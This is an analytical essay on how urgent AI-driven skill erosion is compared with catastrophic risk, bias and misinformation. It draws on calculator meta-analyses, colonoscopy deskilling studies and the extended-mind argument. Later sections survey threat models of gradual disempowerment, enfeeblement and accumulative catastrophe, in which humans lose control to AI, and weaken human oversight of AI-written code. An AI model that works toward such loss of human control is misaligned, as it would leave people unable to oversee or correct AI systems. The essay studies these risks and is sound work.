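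Suppose a delivery driver makes 5,000 trips a year and can no longer find her way without satellite navigation. It fails or misleads her on one trip in 500, and each failure costs her $30 more than it did when she knew the streets. She also liked knowing the city, and would pay $200 a year to have that knowledge back. Losing the skill therefore costs her $500 a year, which is $300 for the ten failures plus the $200. If the navigation becomes ten times as reliable, it fails once a year and her cost falls to $230, most of which is the $200 for the lost knowledge.

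If AI keeps getting more reliable, part of the harm from lost skills will shrink without anyone working on it.

However, the extra harm may grow as failures become rarer, because people get less practice at handling them. Appiah calls this the paradox of partial automation. A driver who gets lost once a year may have no idea what to do, and lose $300 instead of $30. The first part of the formula is then still $300 a year, even though the tool is ten times as reliable. Failures can also happen to everyone at once. Ten thousand drivers getting lost on different days is a nuisance, but if the satellites fail and they all get lost on the same morning, hospitals may not get their supplies.

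The formula leaves out what people gain from the tool, which can be much more than they lose. Appiah compares the gain and loss for colonoscopies. After doctors in the Polish study worked with AI, their detection rate without it was six percentage points lower, but pooled data from 24,000 patients showed that AI assistance raised detection by roughly 20%. Before using AI, the Polish doctors found growths in about 28% of patients, according to Cash and colleagues, so a 20% improvement would add almost six points.

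If the AI caused the whole drop and both results apply to the same doctors, patients as a group benefit as long as the AI is used in more than about half of procedures. They would benefit considerably at a hospital that uses it every time, but might not at one that has the AI in only a few rooms and the same doctors working in all of them.

### What happened with calculators

We can test the argument against past tools, because people have already lived with their effects. The economist David Autor (2024) notes that shoeing horses, typesetting and fur trapping once paid well, and that nobody worked as a software engineer or an oncologist until new inventions created the need. Few people today would give up much to get the typesetters' skills back.

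Calculators are a closer comparison, because they replaced a mental skill that schools teach to everyone. Richard Smith and Arafat Kabir of Johns Hopkins University recall in Work Shift that critics in the mid-1970s warned calculators would make students worse at mathematics for generations. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) reviewed two meta-analyses, one by Hembree and Dessart (1986), which pooled 79 studies, and one by Ellington (2003), which pooled 54 mostly later ones. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between students who learned with calculators and students who learned without them. A difference of 0.1 would move an average student up about four places in a group of 100.

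| What the test measured | Hembree and Dessart | Ellington |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, with calculators forbidden | +0.14 | −0.02 |
| Calculation, with calculators allowed | +0.64 | +0.32 |
| Problem solving | +0.20 | +0.22 |

Students who learned with calculators were about as good at arithmetic without them as other students were. Ellington's dissertation, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000), shows that when tests forbade calculators, low-ability students of all ages and average high school students did better at paper-and-pencil work if they had learned with calculators. High-ability students and average younger students neither gained nor lost.

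The main exception was fourth grade, when children are nine or ten. Across seven studies, Hembree and Dessart found that calculators lowered these children's scores by 0.15. In international data from 2007, children of about this age did worse in countries that let them use calculators freely than in countries that restricted or banned them, while students four years older did better with free use than under a ban. Countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the fourth-grade result.

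How teachers used calculators mattered too. In one English project, primary schools gave children calculators from the start and also taught them ways to calculate in their heads. These children later understood arithmetic better than a comparison group and used calculators less.

The calculator studies are good evidence that a tool needn't stop people learning the skill it replaces, provided someone still teaches the skill. They are much weaker evidence about whether people later forget it, because most tested students straight after the lessons, and too few tested them again later to show whether the skill lasted.

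Calculators are also a favorable case because they are more reliable than language models and replace a much narrower skill. Smith and Kabir add that AI answers look polished even when they are wrong.

### Whether a reliable tool is part of the mind

Some philosophers would question whether a person with a reliable tool has lost anything. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. Another visitor, Inga, remembers it. We would say that Inga knew the address before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers argue that we should also say Otto knew it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

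They apply the same reasoning to someone who always carries a calculator. If it is there whenever they need it, it is part of their basic mental equipment. On this view, the delivery driver can still find her way, but she now uses her phone as well as her brain.

Clark and Chalmers count only some tools as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he consults it constantly, can get at the information easily, and automatically believes what he reads there. They also suggest, less firmly, that he must have consciously accepted the information in the past. In 1998 they thought the internet would fail several of these conditions for most people.

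Clark has since applied the idea to AI. He said in an interview quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes that he expects people to extend their minds routinely with personalized AI. Frankel (2025) reports in *AI may blunt our thinking skills* that Clark considers handing mental work to tools neither good nor bad in itself. But he worries that power outages or cyberattacks could cut people off from AI. He recommends thinking about a subject before asking a chatbot, and he would treat the chatbot like a colleague who is sometimes brilliant and sometimes "entirely off the rails".

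This is sensible advice, but it conflicts with the conditions that Otto's notebook meets. Otto simply believes what he reads in his notebook, rather than treating it as an unreliable colleague. Someone who checks a chatbot's answers, as Clark recommends, isn't using it the way Otto uses his notebook, and someone who believes every answer is overrelying on it. The extended-mind reply therefore works for tools that deserve automatic trust, such as calculators, and will work for chatbots only if they come to deserve it too.

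The reply could even make losing access to a tool seem worse. Clark and Chalmers write that removing the external part of such a system lowers a person's competence just as removing part of the brain would. They also write that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. If they are right, withdrawing an assistant people depend on is closer to injuring them than to canceling a subscription.

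### Which losses are harmless

Appiah's essay is useful because it distinguishes between kinds of deskilling. Some skills disappear along with the task, as Morse code did with the telegraph, and there is almost no chance that anyone will miss them. Other skills were drudgery, like long division on paper or scrubbing laundry by hand. Appiah mentions a neuroscientist who doesn't mind getting worse at writing the routine parts of grant proposals, because drafting them with language models leaves more time for research.

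Sometimes one group loses a skill and another gains from the loss. Appiah describes a Boston bakery, studied by the sociologist Richard Sennett, where in the 1970s Greek men judged the bread by sight and smell. By the 1990s the workers tapped icons on a screen. Workers no longer burned their arms or strained their backs, and many more people, including women, could do the job. It also paid less, and the workers knew that they weren't really bakers.

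Appiah considers two kinds of loss serious. In the one he calls "erosive," people lose basic abilities by relying too much on a tool, and get nothing in return. This can use up a reserve of skills that people rarely need but can't do without in an emergency, such as an airline pilot's ability to fly by hand when the autopilot fails. The chance of such a failure is tiny, but the extra harm from lacking the skill is enormous.

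Not everyone has to keep such a skill, though. The US Naval Academy brought back basic lessons in navigating by the stars because an enemy might jam satellite signals, and Appiah suggests that a few proficient sailors may be enough to guide a fleet. Regular drills could also preserve the skills of office workers who spend most of their time approving AI drafts.

The other serious kind is "constitutive", meaning the loss of abilities that make people who they are, such as judgment, imagination and empathy. People use these abilities every day, not just when a machine breaks down, and much of their value comes from the formula's last term, which a more reliable AI wouldn't change. Even if a perfect assistant always wrote a better letter of condolence than a grieving friend, the friend would still lose something by never learning to write one.

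The argument for lower urgency is therefore convincing for obsolete skills, drudgery, and reserve skills that somebody is paying to maintain. It barely applies to judgment or empathy. Someone who thinks AI is eroding those can accept every claim about reliability and still be alarmed.

### How skill erosion compares with the other three harms

| Harm | Severity | Reversibility | Who consents | Who pays |
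|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill erosion | Usually modest for each person, with deaths possible in fields such as medicine and aviation | Probably good for people who once had the skill | The user, or an employer or school acting for the user | The user, then employers, clients and patients |
| Catastrophic risk | A million deaths or more | None for the dead, and none at all after extinction | Almost nobody | Potentially everyone |
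| Bias | Lost jobs, benefits or medical care | Good for the system, often poor for its victims | The organization that uses the system | The people it misjudges |
| Misinformation | Anything from a wrong answer to a misled electorate | People can change their minds but not a past decision | Chatbot users in part, targets of propaganda not at all | The people misled and anyone their decisions affect |

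The case for treating skill erosion as less urgent is strongest when the comparison is with catastrophic risk. If schools and hospitals ignored skill erosion for five years, many people would be worse at their jobs but could retrain, whereas deaths from an engineered pandemic would be permanent. This is the reasoning behind OpenAI's test for harms that are "instantaneous or irremediable". A pandemic could also kill people who have never used a computer and would lose few skills to AI. However, the comparison assumes that the two harms are separate. If engineers lose the skills they need to supervise powerful AI, postponing work on skill erosion also postpones some of the work on catastrophic risk.

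The argument for treating skill erosion as less urgent than bias depends mainly on consent and on whether the person harmed gets something in return. Consent matters morally because many people think a harm is worse when someone else imposes it. It also affects how urgently others need to act. A writer who notices that she can no longer start a paragraph without help can turn the assistant off tomorrow, but an applicant rejected by a biased system has to wait for an employer, a court or a regulator. Unlike the applicant, the writer also got something in return for her lost skill.

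Reversibility is a reason to treat skill erosion as more urgent, because lost skills are harder to restore than a biased program is to fix. A company can retrain a biased hiring program once and improve it for every later applicant, but if a million people forget how to do something, each of them has to practice again. A better argument for ranking bias first is that its victims can't protect themselves.

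The case for lower urgency is weakest when skill erosion is compared with misinformation. Someone who gets a false answer from a chatbot chose to use it just as freely as someone whose skills fade from using it, and in both cases the user is harmed first. False beliefs may well be easier to reverse than skill loss, since a person can correct one in a minute but may need months to relearn a skill. The measured effects of misinformation are also not clearly larger, given the British trials of chatbots and the lack of evidence that AI fakes decided the 2024 elections.

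Misinformation has deadlines that skill erosion usually lacks. Voters who learn the truth a week after an election have learned it too late, as has a patient who learns it after taking the wrong drug. People who run propaganda campaigns also adapt to defenses, while nobody is deliberately eroding doctors' ability to find growths. These are reasons to act quickly before an election or during an epidemic, but they don't show that misinformation in general should come before skill erosion.

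### Where the premises fail

Only people who once had a skill can relearn it. A trainee who has always worked with AI has to learn the job for the first time, perhaps at 35 with a full workload. It is uncertain how common this "never-skilling" is. The Next Web notes that there is no direct evidence of it from medical training yet, so the concern in medicine comes from theories of learning and studies in other fields.

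Children are a bigger worry, because they may lose more than individual skills. Cash and colleagues note that schooling is one of the few things associated with modest changes in basic mental abilities, and they leave open whether handing work to AI in early childhood could change those abilities too. The calculator studies are a small warning, since the clearest harm they found was to nine- and ten-year-olds.

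Relearning a skill also usually requires a teacher. The Naval Academy could bring back navigation by the stars because somebody still knew how to do it. Suppose that only doctors over 50 can read a certain kind of scan without AI, and that they will all retire within 15 years. Until then, a hospital can restore the skill by pairing each of them with younger colleagues. Afterward, people would have to work it out again from books and old cases. Delay would do little harm for most of those 15 years, but it could do a great deal if it ran past the last retirement. *Will AI Bury Future Generations in Cognitive Debt?* (Badré and Ingen-Housz, 2025) similarly warns companies that if they hand all codified knowledge to machines, later generations will find it ever harder to learn by doing.

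The second premise fails for skills that people need in order to check the AI's work. The driver knows when her navigation has failed because she is in the wrong street, but a junior lawyer who never learned to read case law may not notice that a chatbot has misread a judgment. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a loop in which people who lose the ability to solve problems themselves also get worse at judging when to trust the AI, and so rely on it more. If they never notice its mistakes, they will overestimate its reliability and underestimate the harm of losing the skill.

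Skill erosion is slow, but it isn't very visible. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that harms to thinking are harder to spot early than toxic or violent content, which appears on the screen. A worker's results can even improve as their skill fades, because the AI is doing more of the work. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports a 2026 survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. But a physician would have to work unaided for a while to tell how much skill they had lost, and few hospitals ask anyone to do that.

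The fourth premise assumes that the person who chooses the tool also bears the harm of losing the skill, but many workers don't choose their tools. Smith and Kabir warn that companies pushing AI into every task risk having employees who look productive but can't work without it. The employer gets the extra output now, while the employee may fail another company's AI-free test years later. According to Communications of the ACM, wages for a job also fall when people with little training can do it with AI.

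Even employers who see the problem may leave it to others. A law firm that stops training juniors saves money and can hire experienced lawyers from its rivals, but if every firm does this, there will eventually be no experienced lawyers to hire. AI-free tests would help a firm find the remaining skilled applicants, but they wouldn't train new ones. Companies that sell AI have even less reason to act, because the obvious remedy is for people to use AI less.

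The erosion of most skills doesn't cause deaths or violate rights. Nobody dies, for example, because an accountant can't add up a column of figures. But surgeons, pilots and power station operators may need their skills when equipment fails, and people could die if those skills have eroded. A ranking that treats skill erosion as a single harm understates the risk in these jobs.

The scarcity of attention matters less here than it seems, because most of the people who could reduce skill erosion are teachers, medical boards and managers, who weren't going to work on pandemics anyway. A medical school can require students to read scans unaided before they use AI without taking money from safety research. Scarcity matters more for a biosecurity expert, who would neglect pandemics by spending a year on homework policy, or for a large foundation or national AI regulator deciding what to do first.

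The case supports only a narrow claim. Skill erosion is less urgent than catastrophic risk, and often less urgent than bias, when an adult already has the skill, chose the tool and can go back to practicing, the tool is reliable, and other people can still teach the skill. A 50-year-old accountant who lets software do her sums meets these conditions. Almost none of them hold for a 22-year-old auditor who never learns to recognize a forged invoice because the firm has an AI check every one. Even for the accountant, "less urgent" means only that little is lost by waiting. If millions of people gave up a skill they valued, the total loss could be very large, even if they could all get it back.

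## The case that skill erosion is ranked too low

An auditor who never learned to recognize a forged invoice does no harm until she has to check one. People who want skill erosion ranked higher expect many such failures in accounting firms, hospitals, courts and AI companies. Their most important argument is that skill erosion helps cause misinformation, bias and catastrophic risk. They also argue that AI researchers neglect it, that a whole profession can lose a skill for good, and that losing one's abilities is bad even if nothing goes wrong.

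### How little AI researchers study it

Chalkidis and Søgaard looked for signs of neglect in two places. They first searched the technical reports and other documents that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, published about their models from 2022 to 2025. They searched for keywords on topics such as hate speech, nuclear weapons and deskilling, and read the matches to check that each word had the relevant meaning. The companies had discussed discrimination and harmful content from the beginning, and they wrote more about weapons and cyberattacks in the last two of those years. They wrote far less about how relying on AI affects users' thinking and mental health.

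The other search covered the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the ACL conferences on language processing). These conferences published about 18,000 papers in 2025. More than 2,000 of those papers concerned AI safety, ten dealt with cognitive and mental health, and none dealt with deskilling.

That zero is weak evidence because the search for deskilling used only three terms ("offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation"), and there were too many papers to check the results by hand. A paper on how programmers learn with AI would count only if its title or abstract used one of those terms. Kulveit's *Position* (2025), an ICML paper, warns that people could permanently lose their influence over society as AI replaces them, but its abstract uses none of the three.

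The conferences are also an odd place to look for research on skill erosion. Chalkidis and Søgaard's own evidence that AI erodes skills includes the Polish colonoscopy study, which came out in a medical journal, and a survey of office workers from a conference on human-computer interaction. They did search one conference that welcomes research on people as well as technology, and found a similar pattern. Their count supports the narrower claim that the people who build language models publish almost nothing on whether users lose skills. This still matters, because those people could design chatbots differently.

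Even a perfect count of AI conference papers on skill erosion would measure how little attention the problem gets, not how severe it is. Conferences also publish little about problems that do little harm.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the gap, which they say rest heavily on their own perception:

- **Regulation:** companies deal first with risks that the law covers, and among AI laws and proposals only recent Chinese rules directly address deskilling or addiction.
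- **Profit:** companies want products that people trust and enjoy, and they earn less if people use chatbots less.
- **Visibility:** a fading skill is harder to identify than a hateful sentence.
- **Easy wins:** researchers under pressure to publish choose problems where they expect quick progress.
- **Industry influence:** companies have the money, computers and staff, so university researchers tend to study what companies study.

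If skill erosion gets little research mainly because there is no profit in it, there may be cheap, useful work that nobody has done. But if the main reason is that fading skills are hard to identify, an extra dollar might achieve little. Chalkidis and Søgaard tried a simple remedy, instructing a DeepSeek chatbot to protect the user's thinking skills by asking questions. When a user wanted a recipe, it asked about the request instead of immediately giving a long answer. They tried this on only three examples and didn't measure whether anyone learned more. A trial that gave half its users the questioning version would show much more about how tractable the problem is than another count of papers.

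### How skill erosion could cause the other harms

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use a formula from general risk analysis:

**Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability ÷ ability to cope**

The formula is a guide to thinking and isn't meant for calculation. A chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using safer chemicals, the exposure by moving away from towns, and the vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. Skilled people mostly affect vulnerability. An auditor who can recognize a forged invoice makes her firm less vulnerable to forgery, and if she loses that skill, the same number of forgeries will do more damage.

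Misinformation does more damage when people can't judge an answer. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites research in which people were poor at assessing the accuracy of a language model's answers and often overconfident in their assessments. The research doesn't show that using AI made them worse at this. In the British trials, people who researched politics with a chatbot ended up about as well informed as those who used a search engine, so any damage from misjudged answers was too small to show up there.

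A reviewer who defers to a biased system lets its decisions through, but people can defer without having lost any skill. Hazra and colleagues mention research in which people who worked with a poor AI lie detector often did worse than they could have done alone. Ibrahim and colleagues note that even skilled professionals accept plausible errors when they have no time to check. More training wouldn't help a benefits officer who has two minutes for each file, and it wouldn't have helped Dutch officials find out why their program had flagged a family.

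So far, incident reports don't show that skill loss is making people defer more to AI. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models read 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database and counted a case as overreliance only when all three labeled it that way. The number of these cases grew with the total number of reports, but their share stayed fairly steady. If fading skills were making people rely on AI more carelessly, that share should probably have risen, although a changing mix of incidents could hide the effect.

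The link between skill erosion and catastrophic risk has the least evidence and the highest stakes. A young engineer might learn to program with an AI and, ten years later, be responsible for reviewing the code that AI systems write for power grids.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An AI writes much of her practice code | Plausible | Programmers work faster with AI, so employers encourage it |
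| She understands code less well and is worse at finding bugs | Some evidence | An experiment with novice engineers |
| She overestimates what the AI can do | Some evidence | A trial with consultants learning data science |
| She approves a dangerous flaw that she would otherwise have caught | Conjecture | No study has followed trainees for long enough |
| Other reviewers and automated checks miss it too | Conjecture | Depends on how good those checks become |
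| The flaw contributes to a catastrophe | Conjecture | It has never happened |

Chalkidis and Søgaard summarize two experiments. Shen and Tamkin studied 52 novice engineers and found that those who had AI help showed weaker understanding and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively. Wiles and colleagues studied almost 1,000 consultants. Those with AI did better at the tasks but worse at answering technical questions and spotting the AI's limitations, and they were more confident in its abilities. So the early links have support, although the two studies covered different people doing different work.

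The main uncertainty is whether human reviewers will still matter when she has that job. Her lack of skill will make little difference if automated checkers become far better than people at finding flaws, but she may be the only independent check if they miss the same flaws as the AI that wrote the code.

Even a weak link between skill erosion and catastrophic risk could matter. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, and a tenth of that risk comes from flaws that human reviewers miss. If lost skills raise the share of flaws they miss from 20% to 30%, the risk from missed flaws grows by half, and the total risk rises from 1% to 1.05%. With 8 billion people alive, that is 4 million more expected deaths. The figures are invented, but it is hard to think of a direct harm from skill erosion that would kill as many people.

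This argument is a good reason to treat training the people who supervise powerful AI as a way of preventing catastrophe. It doesn't put skill erosion above catastrophic risk, because the 4 million deaths are part of the catastrophic total. It also gives little reason to worry about people using chatbots to write cover letters.

### Narrow and broad deskilling

Losing a broad ability, such as reasoning, writing or judgment, does more widespread damage than losing a narrow skill, such as mental arithmetic. Ibrahim and colleagues worry more about the broad abilities, which people use for almost everything. Someone who gets worse at weighing the arguments in a report may also get worse at choosing a pension or seeing through a politician's excuse.

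This worry assumes that a loss in one task spreads to others, and the evidence for that is thin. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a study by Gerlich of more than 600 people, in which those who depended more on AI tools did worse on critical thinking. But people who dislike thinking critically may use AI more. Lee and colleagues surveyed more than 300 knowledge workers and found that those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. They also said that fear of bad outcomes, such as legal trouble, made them think harder, which suggests that some of them had stopped using an ability they still had.

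Ibrahim and colleagues cite more informative evidence from randomized experiments, in which people who wrote with a language model produced less varied ideas and more similar phrasing, even after they stopped using it. This is a lasting effect on a broad ability, though more similar writing isn't necessarily worse.

Losses in one skill may not spread to others. Brain training mostly improves the task people practice, so giving up one task may mostly weaken that task. What looks like broad deskilling would then be many narrow losses at once. That would still be serious for someone who hands over her writing, planning and checking to AI, but she would keep the skills she went on using.

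### Why a profession may not recover

A person who has lost a skill can usually relearn it by taking a course and practicing. To recover a skill, a profession also needs colleges, training posts and teachers, and these can disappear before AI is able to do the job. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call this "anticipatory disinvestment". Employers stop training people for tasks they expect AI to take over, and students choose other subjects. The resulting shortage of skilled workers makes employers more dependent on AI.

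A country might have 600 court interpreters, with 20 retiring each year and 20 trainees replacing them. If its colleges expect AI to take over and close their courses, only 400 interpreters will remain after ten years. If the courts then discover that the AI mistranslates frightened witnesses who speak in dialect, the country will be 200 interpreters short, even though no interpreter has lost any skill. It will have to find teachers, reopen the courses and wait several years for the first graduates. After 30 years without trainees, no interpreters would be left to teach new ones.

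In the 2000s, the US government needed more Fogbank, a classified material used in nuclear warheads, but it had few records of how to make it, and nearly all the staff who knew had retired or left. It eventually relearned the process, after years of delay and at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. The loss of many skills may therefore be reversible, but recovery can be slow and expensive even when an organization is rich and highly motivated.

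Cuts to training aren't inevitable, either. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. Hospitals kept training radiologists and still need them. The danger is greater in fields where training is expensive, few people notice a shortage coming, and no professional body protects the training posts.

### How gradual losses could become a catastrophe

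Some writers think these losses could eventually threaten humanity. Grey and Segerie point out that such risks don't require any single AI system to behave badly. These risks might not kill anyone, so they count as catastrophes only if the definition includes a permanent loss of human control over the future.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use "enfeeblement" to describe a future in which people have handed so many important tasks to machines that they can no longer govern themselves. In their scenario, organizations give AI more control because those that are slower to do so fall behind. Displaced workers find it hard to return to their industries, and people have little reason to learn things that machines do better. The argument depends on AI being able to do nearly all important work and on hardly anyone keeping the old skills in reserve. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves list enfeeblement among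 "speculative" hazards.

The main objection is that depending on something is different from being under its control. Most people depend on power stations they couldn't run, without being governed by them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic way of getting it back. Defenders of the enfeeblement argument can reply that skill is one of those ways, because a government that wants to take decisions back from an AI needs officials who can make them. This is a good reply, but it also suggests a fairly cheap remedy, since a country could keep a few thousand people in practice without asking everyone to give up AI.

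Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive risks, in which one abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI ruins humanity, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived destroys it. Her example is set in 2040, after years of manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic instability and rights violations. A cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any news source can't agree on what to do, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

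Skill erosion could easily make this scenario worse, even though it isn't one of the harms in it. A blackout lasts longer if the engineers have never restarted a grid without AI. The argument depends on the assumptions that the harms make each other worse, that the world is too interconnected to contain them, and that society becomes less able to repair itself.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse in their accounts. People also strike, protest, pass laws and refuse to use products, and he expects serious conflict over AI long before society collapses. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and could answer that each one leaves society a little more fragile, but she offers no measurements to show this. She cites COVID-19 as an example of how fast a local crisis can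 spread, but societies recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a global shock would be permanent.

In "Gradual Disempowerment," Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. About 60% of US economic output goes to workers, and governments depend on citizens for taxes and military service. If AI does the work more cheaply, employers will need fewer people, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to voters. Companies could use their growing wealth to shift laws and public opinion in favor of replacing more workers. The argument assumes that AI becomes better and cheaper than people at almost everything, that anyone who holds back loses out to competitors, and that people fail to coordinate in time.

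This scenario is mainly about bargaining power. A country full of brilliant engineers would be in the same position if AI engineers cost less. Skill erosion makes it harder to take the work back, but preserving skills wouldn't prevent the problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes an earlier stage where skills matter more, when people with AI assistants outcompete people without them. If those with assistants let the AI's judgments replace their own, important work may stop reflecting human values while humans still officially do it.

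*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that a slow danger can wait. An AI takeover may become obvious only when it is too late to stop, and powerful opponents would resist any response. A gradual loss of influence gives people time to understand the problem, and they could use better AI to help solve it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that noticing the problem may not be enough, because the companies and governments that would have to act will be under pressure to keep replacing people. Skill erosion strengthens this reply, since waiting is safe only if the people who must respond later still have the skills to do so. I find the objection persuasive as a reason for most safety researchers to work on sudden dangers first, but much weaker as a reason to let training programs close in the meantime.

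### The value of using one's own abilities

The philosopher Avigail Ferdman gives a reason to protect skills even when losing them causes no accidents. As Chalkidis and Søgaard summarize her paper *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (2025), she wants society to protect people's core capacities to know things, relate to others, create, and make choices. On this view, exercising these capacities is part of a good life. Someone who has an assistant settle every quarrel with her sister and write every birthday message is missing something worthwhile, even if she never comes to any harm.

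Ferdman calls the problem structural because people develop these capacities through habit and control over what they do. Both require schools, jobs and products that leave room for practice. An employee whose manager expects ten reports a day has no room to practice.

Not everyone accepts this account of a good life. If the woman would rather spend the time gardening, many economists would say the assistant has made her better off. She may also develop other abilities in the garden. The argument is therefore strongest when nothing replaces the lost ability.

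It also makes the other three harms look worse. A biased program that keeps a qualified nurse out of work stops her from using her abilities, and extinction would stop everyone from using theirs. Skill erosion stands out mainly for the number of people it could affect. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite estimates that more than a billion people use generative AI. If each lost 1% of what makes a year worth living, the total annual loss would equal ten million good years. Nobody has measured whether the figure is 1%, zero, or a net gain. The expert panel's severity scale had no column for this kind of loss, so the panel's low ranking of overreliance is hardly evidence against Ferdman.

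## How large measured skill losses are and whether they reverse

The urgency of skill erosion depends on how much skill people lose when they use AI and how easily they regain it. Researchers have only recently begun to measure either. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts with advisers from over 30 countries, says early evidence suggests that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking, and cites the Polish colonoscopy study as one example.

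Most of the skill losses researchers have found were between 5 and 20 percentage points on tests taken without AI. Nearly all of those tests took place within minutes or months of using AI. Several studies found no loss or even a gain.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, which are bowel growths that are usually harmless but can turn into cancer. The detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate at four Polish clinics in the three months before and the three months after they introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. When they worked without AI, their detection rate fell from 28.4%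 of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The six-point fall comes from comparing patients who came in the autumn of 2021 with patients who came that winter, and nobody randomly assigned them to those periods. Some summaries mistakenly call the study randomized. The mistake is understandable because, once the clinics had the AI, they took part in a trial that switched it on or off according to the date, so patients didn't choose whether they got it.

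The two groups differed. Poland suspended its national screening program in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers detection, but more of them were men, which raises it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall in detection. They had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, so they couldn't check whether busier doctors had hurried.

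Chance could also explain part of the fall. The two clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest drops, including one of 12 points from 39.7%. The five women among the doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be noise. The women may have had an unusually good autumn and then fallen back toward the average, which is more plausible than AI harming mainly the women's detection rates.

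Even if the AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may have lost attention rather than skill. A doctor can start paying attention again the next day but may need months to rebuild a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors practice spotting growths less and put the effort into other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. Budzyń and colleagues called their own work "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics.

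### Whether other colonoscopy studies found the same

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), the closest thing to a replication, found no lasting loss. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across.

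| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors' final rate was about the same as their first after adjusting for differences between patients, although the unadjusted final rate was better. Six of the 13 doctors ended up worse than they started, five ended up better and two stayed the same.

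Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors did worse without AI during a period when they still used it on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. But the Norwegian study can't show a recovery, because nobody measured the doctors' unaided detection during the AI phase, and they may never have lost any skill. The AI didn't help the experienced doctors, so perhaps they never relied on it. The results for those doctors are also compatible with a fall of about five points, and because the study ignored the smallest growths, it could have missed a loss that mostly affects detection of those growths.

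In a longer study, a Japanese hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, so its doctors kept switching between working with and without it, as the Polish doctors did. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues found in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* that detection without AI didn't decline. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. Doctors who had high detection rates before the AI arrived kept improving even in the rooms without it, and the others stayed about the same.

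This is the strongest evidence against the Polish result, though three years of ordinary practice could have hidden a small loss. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also notes that people who developed the AI were on the research team. Okumura's team itself says in *Reply to Henry and East* that the methods used in studies of deskilling in colonoscopy have differed too much to support definitive conclusions.

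There is even some evidence against never-skilling. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer on each inspection, perhaps because the AI's frequent alerts had got them into the habit of looking carefully. The study included 6,000 patients but only six doctors, so the AI group may have contained one or two people who were already better at spotting adenomas.

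In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed the wider evidence on AI and doctors' diagnoses. He classed the Polish result as a "signal" and concluded that existing studies don't establish how large or lasting such harms are. A better trial would randomly assign doctors, rather than patients, to work with or without AI for a year, then test all the doctors without it.

### When the gain from AI outweighs the loss

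Suppose the Polish fall is real and the AI caused it. Appiah's figures then imply that patients benefit overall if doctors use AI in more than about half of examinations, but the threshold depends on how much AI raises detection. Let *g* be the number of percentage points by which detection with AI exceeds the old level, and let *u* be the share of examinations in which the hospital uses it. The average change in detection is:

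**u × g − (1 − u) × 6**

This is positive when *u* is greater than 6 ÷ (6 + *g*).

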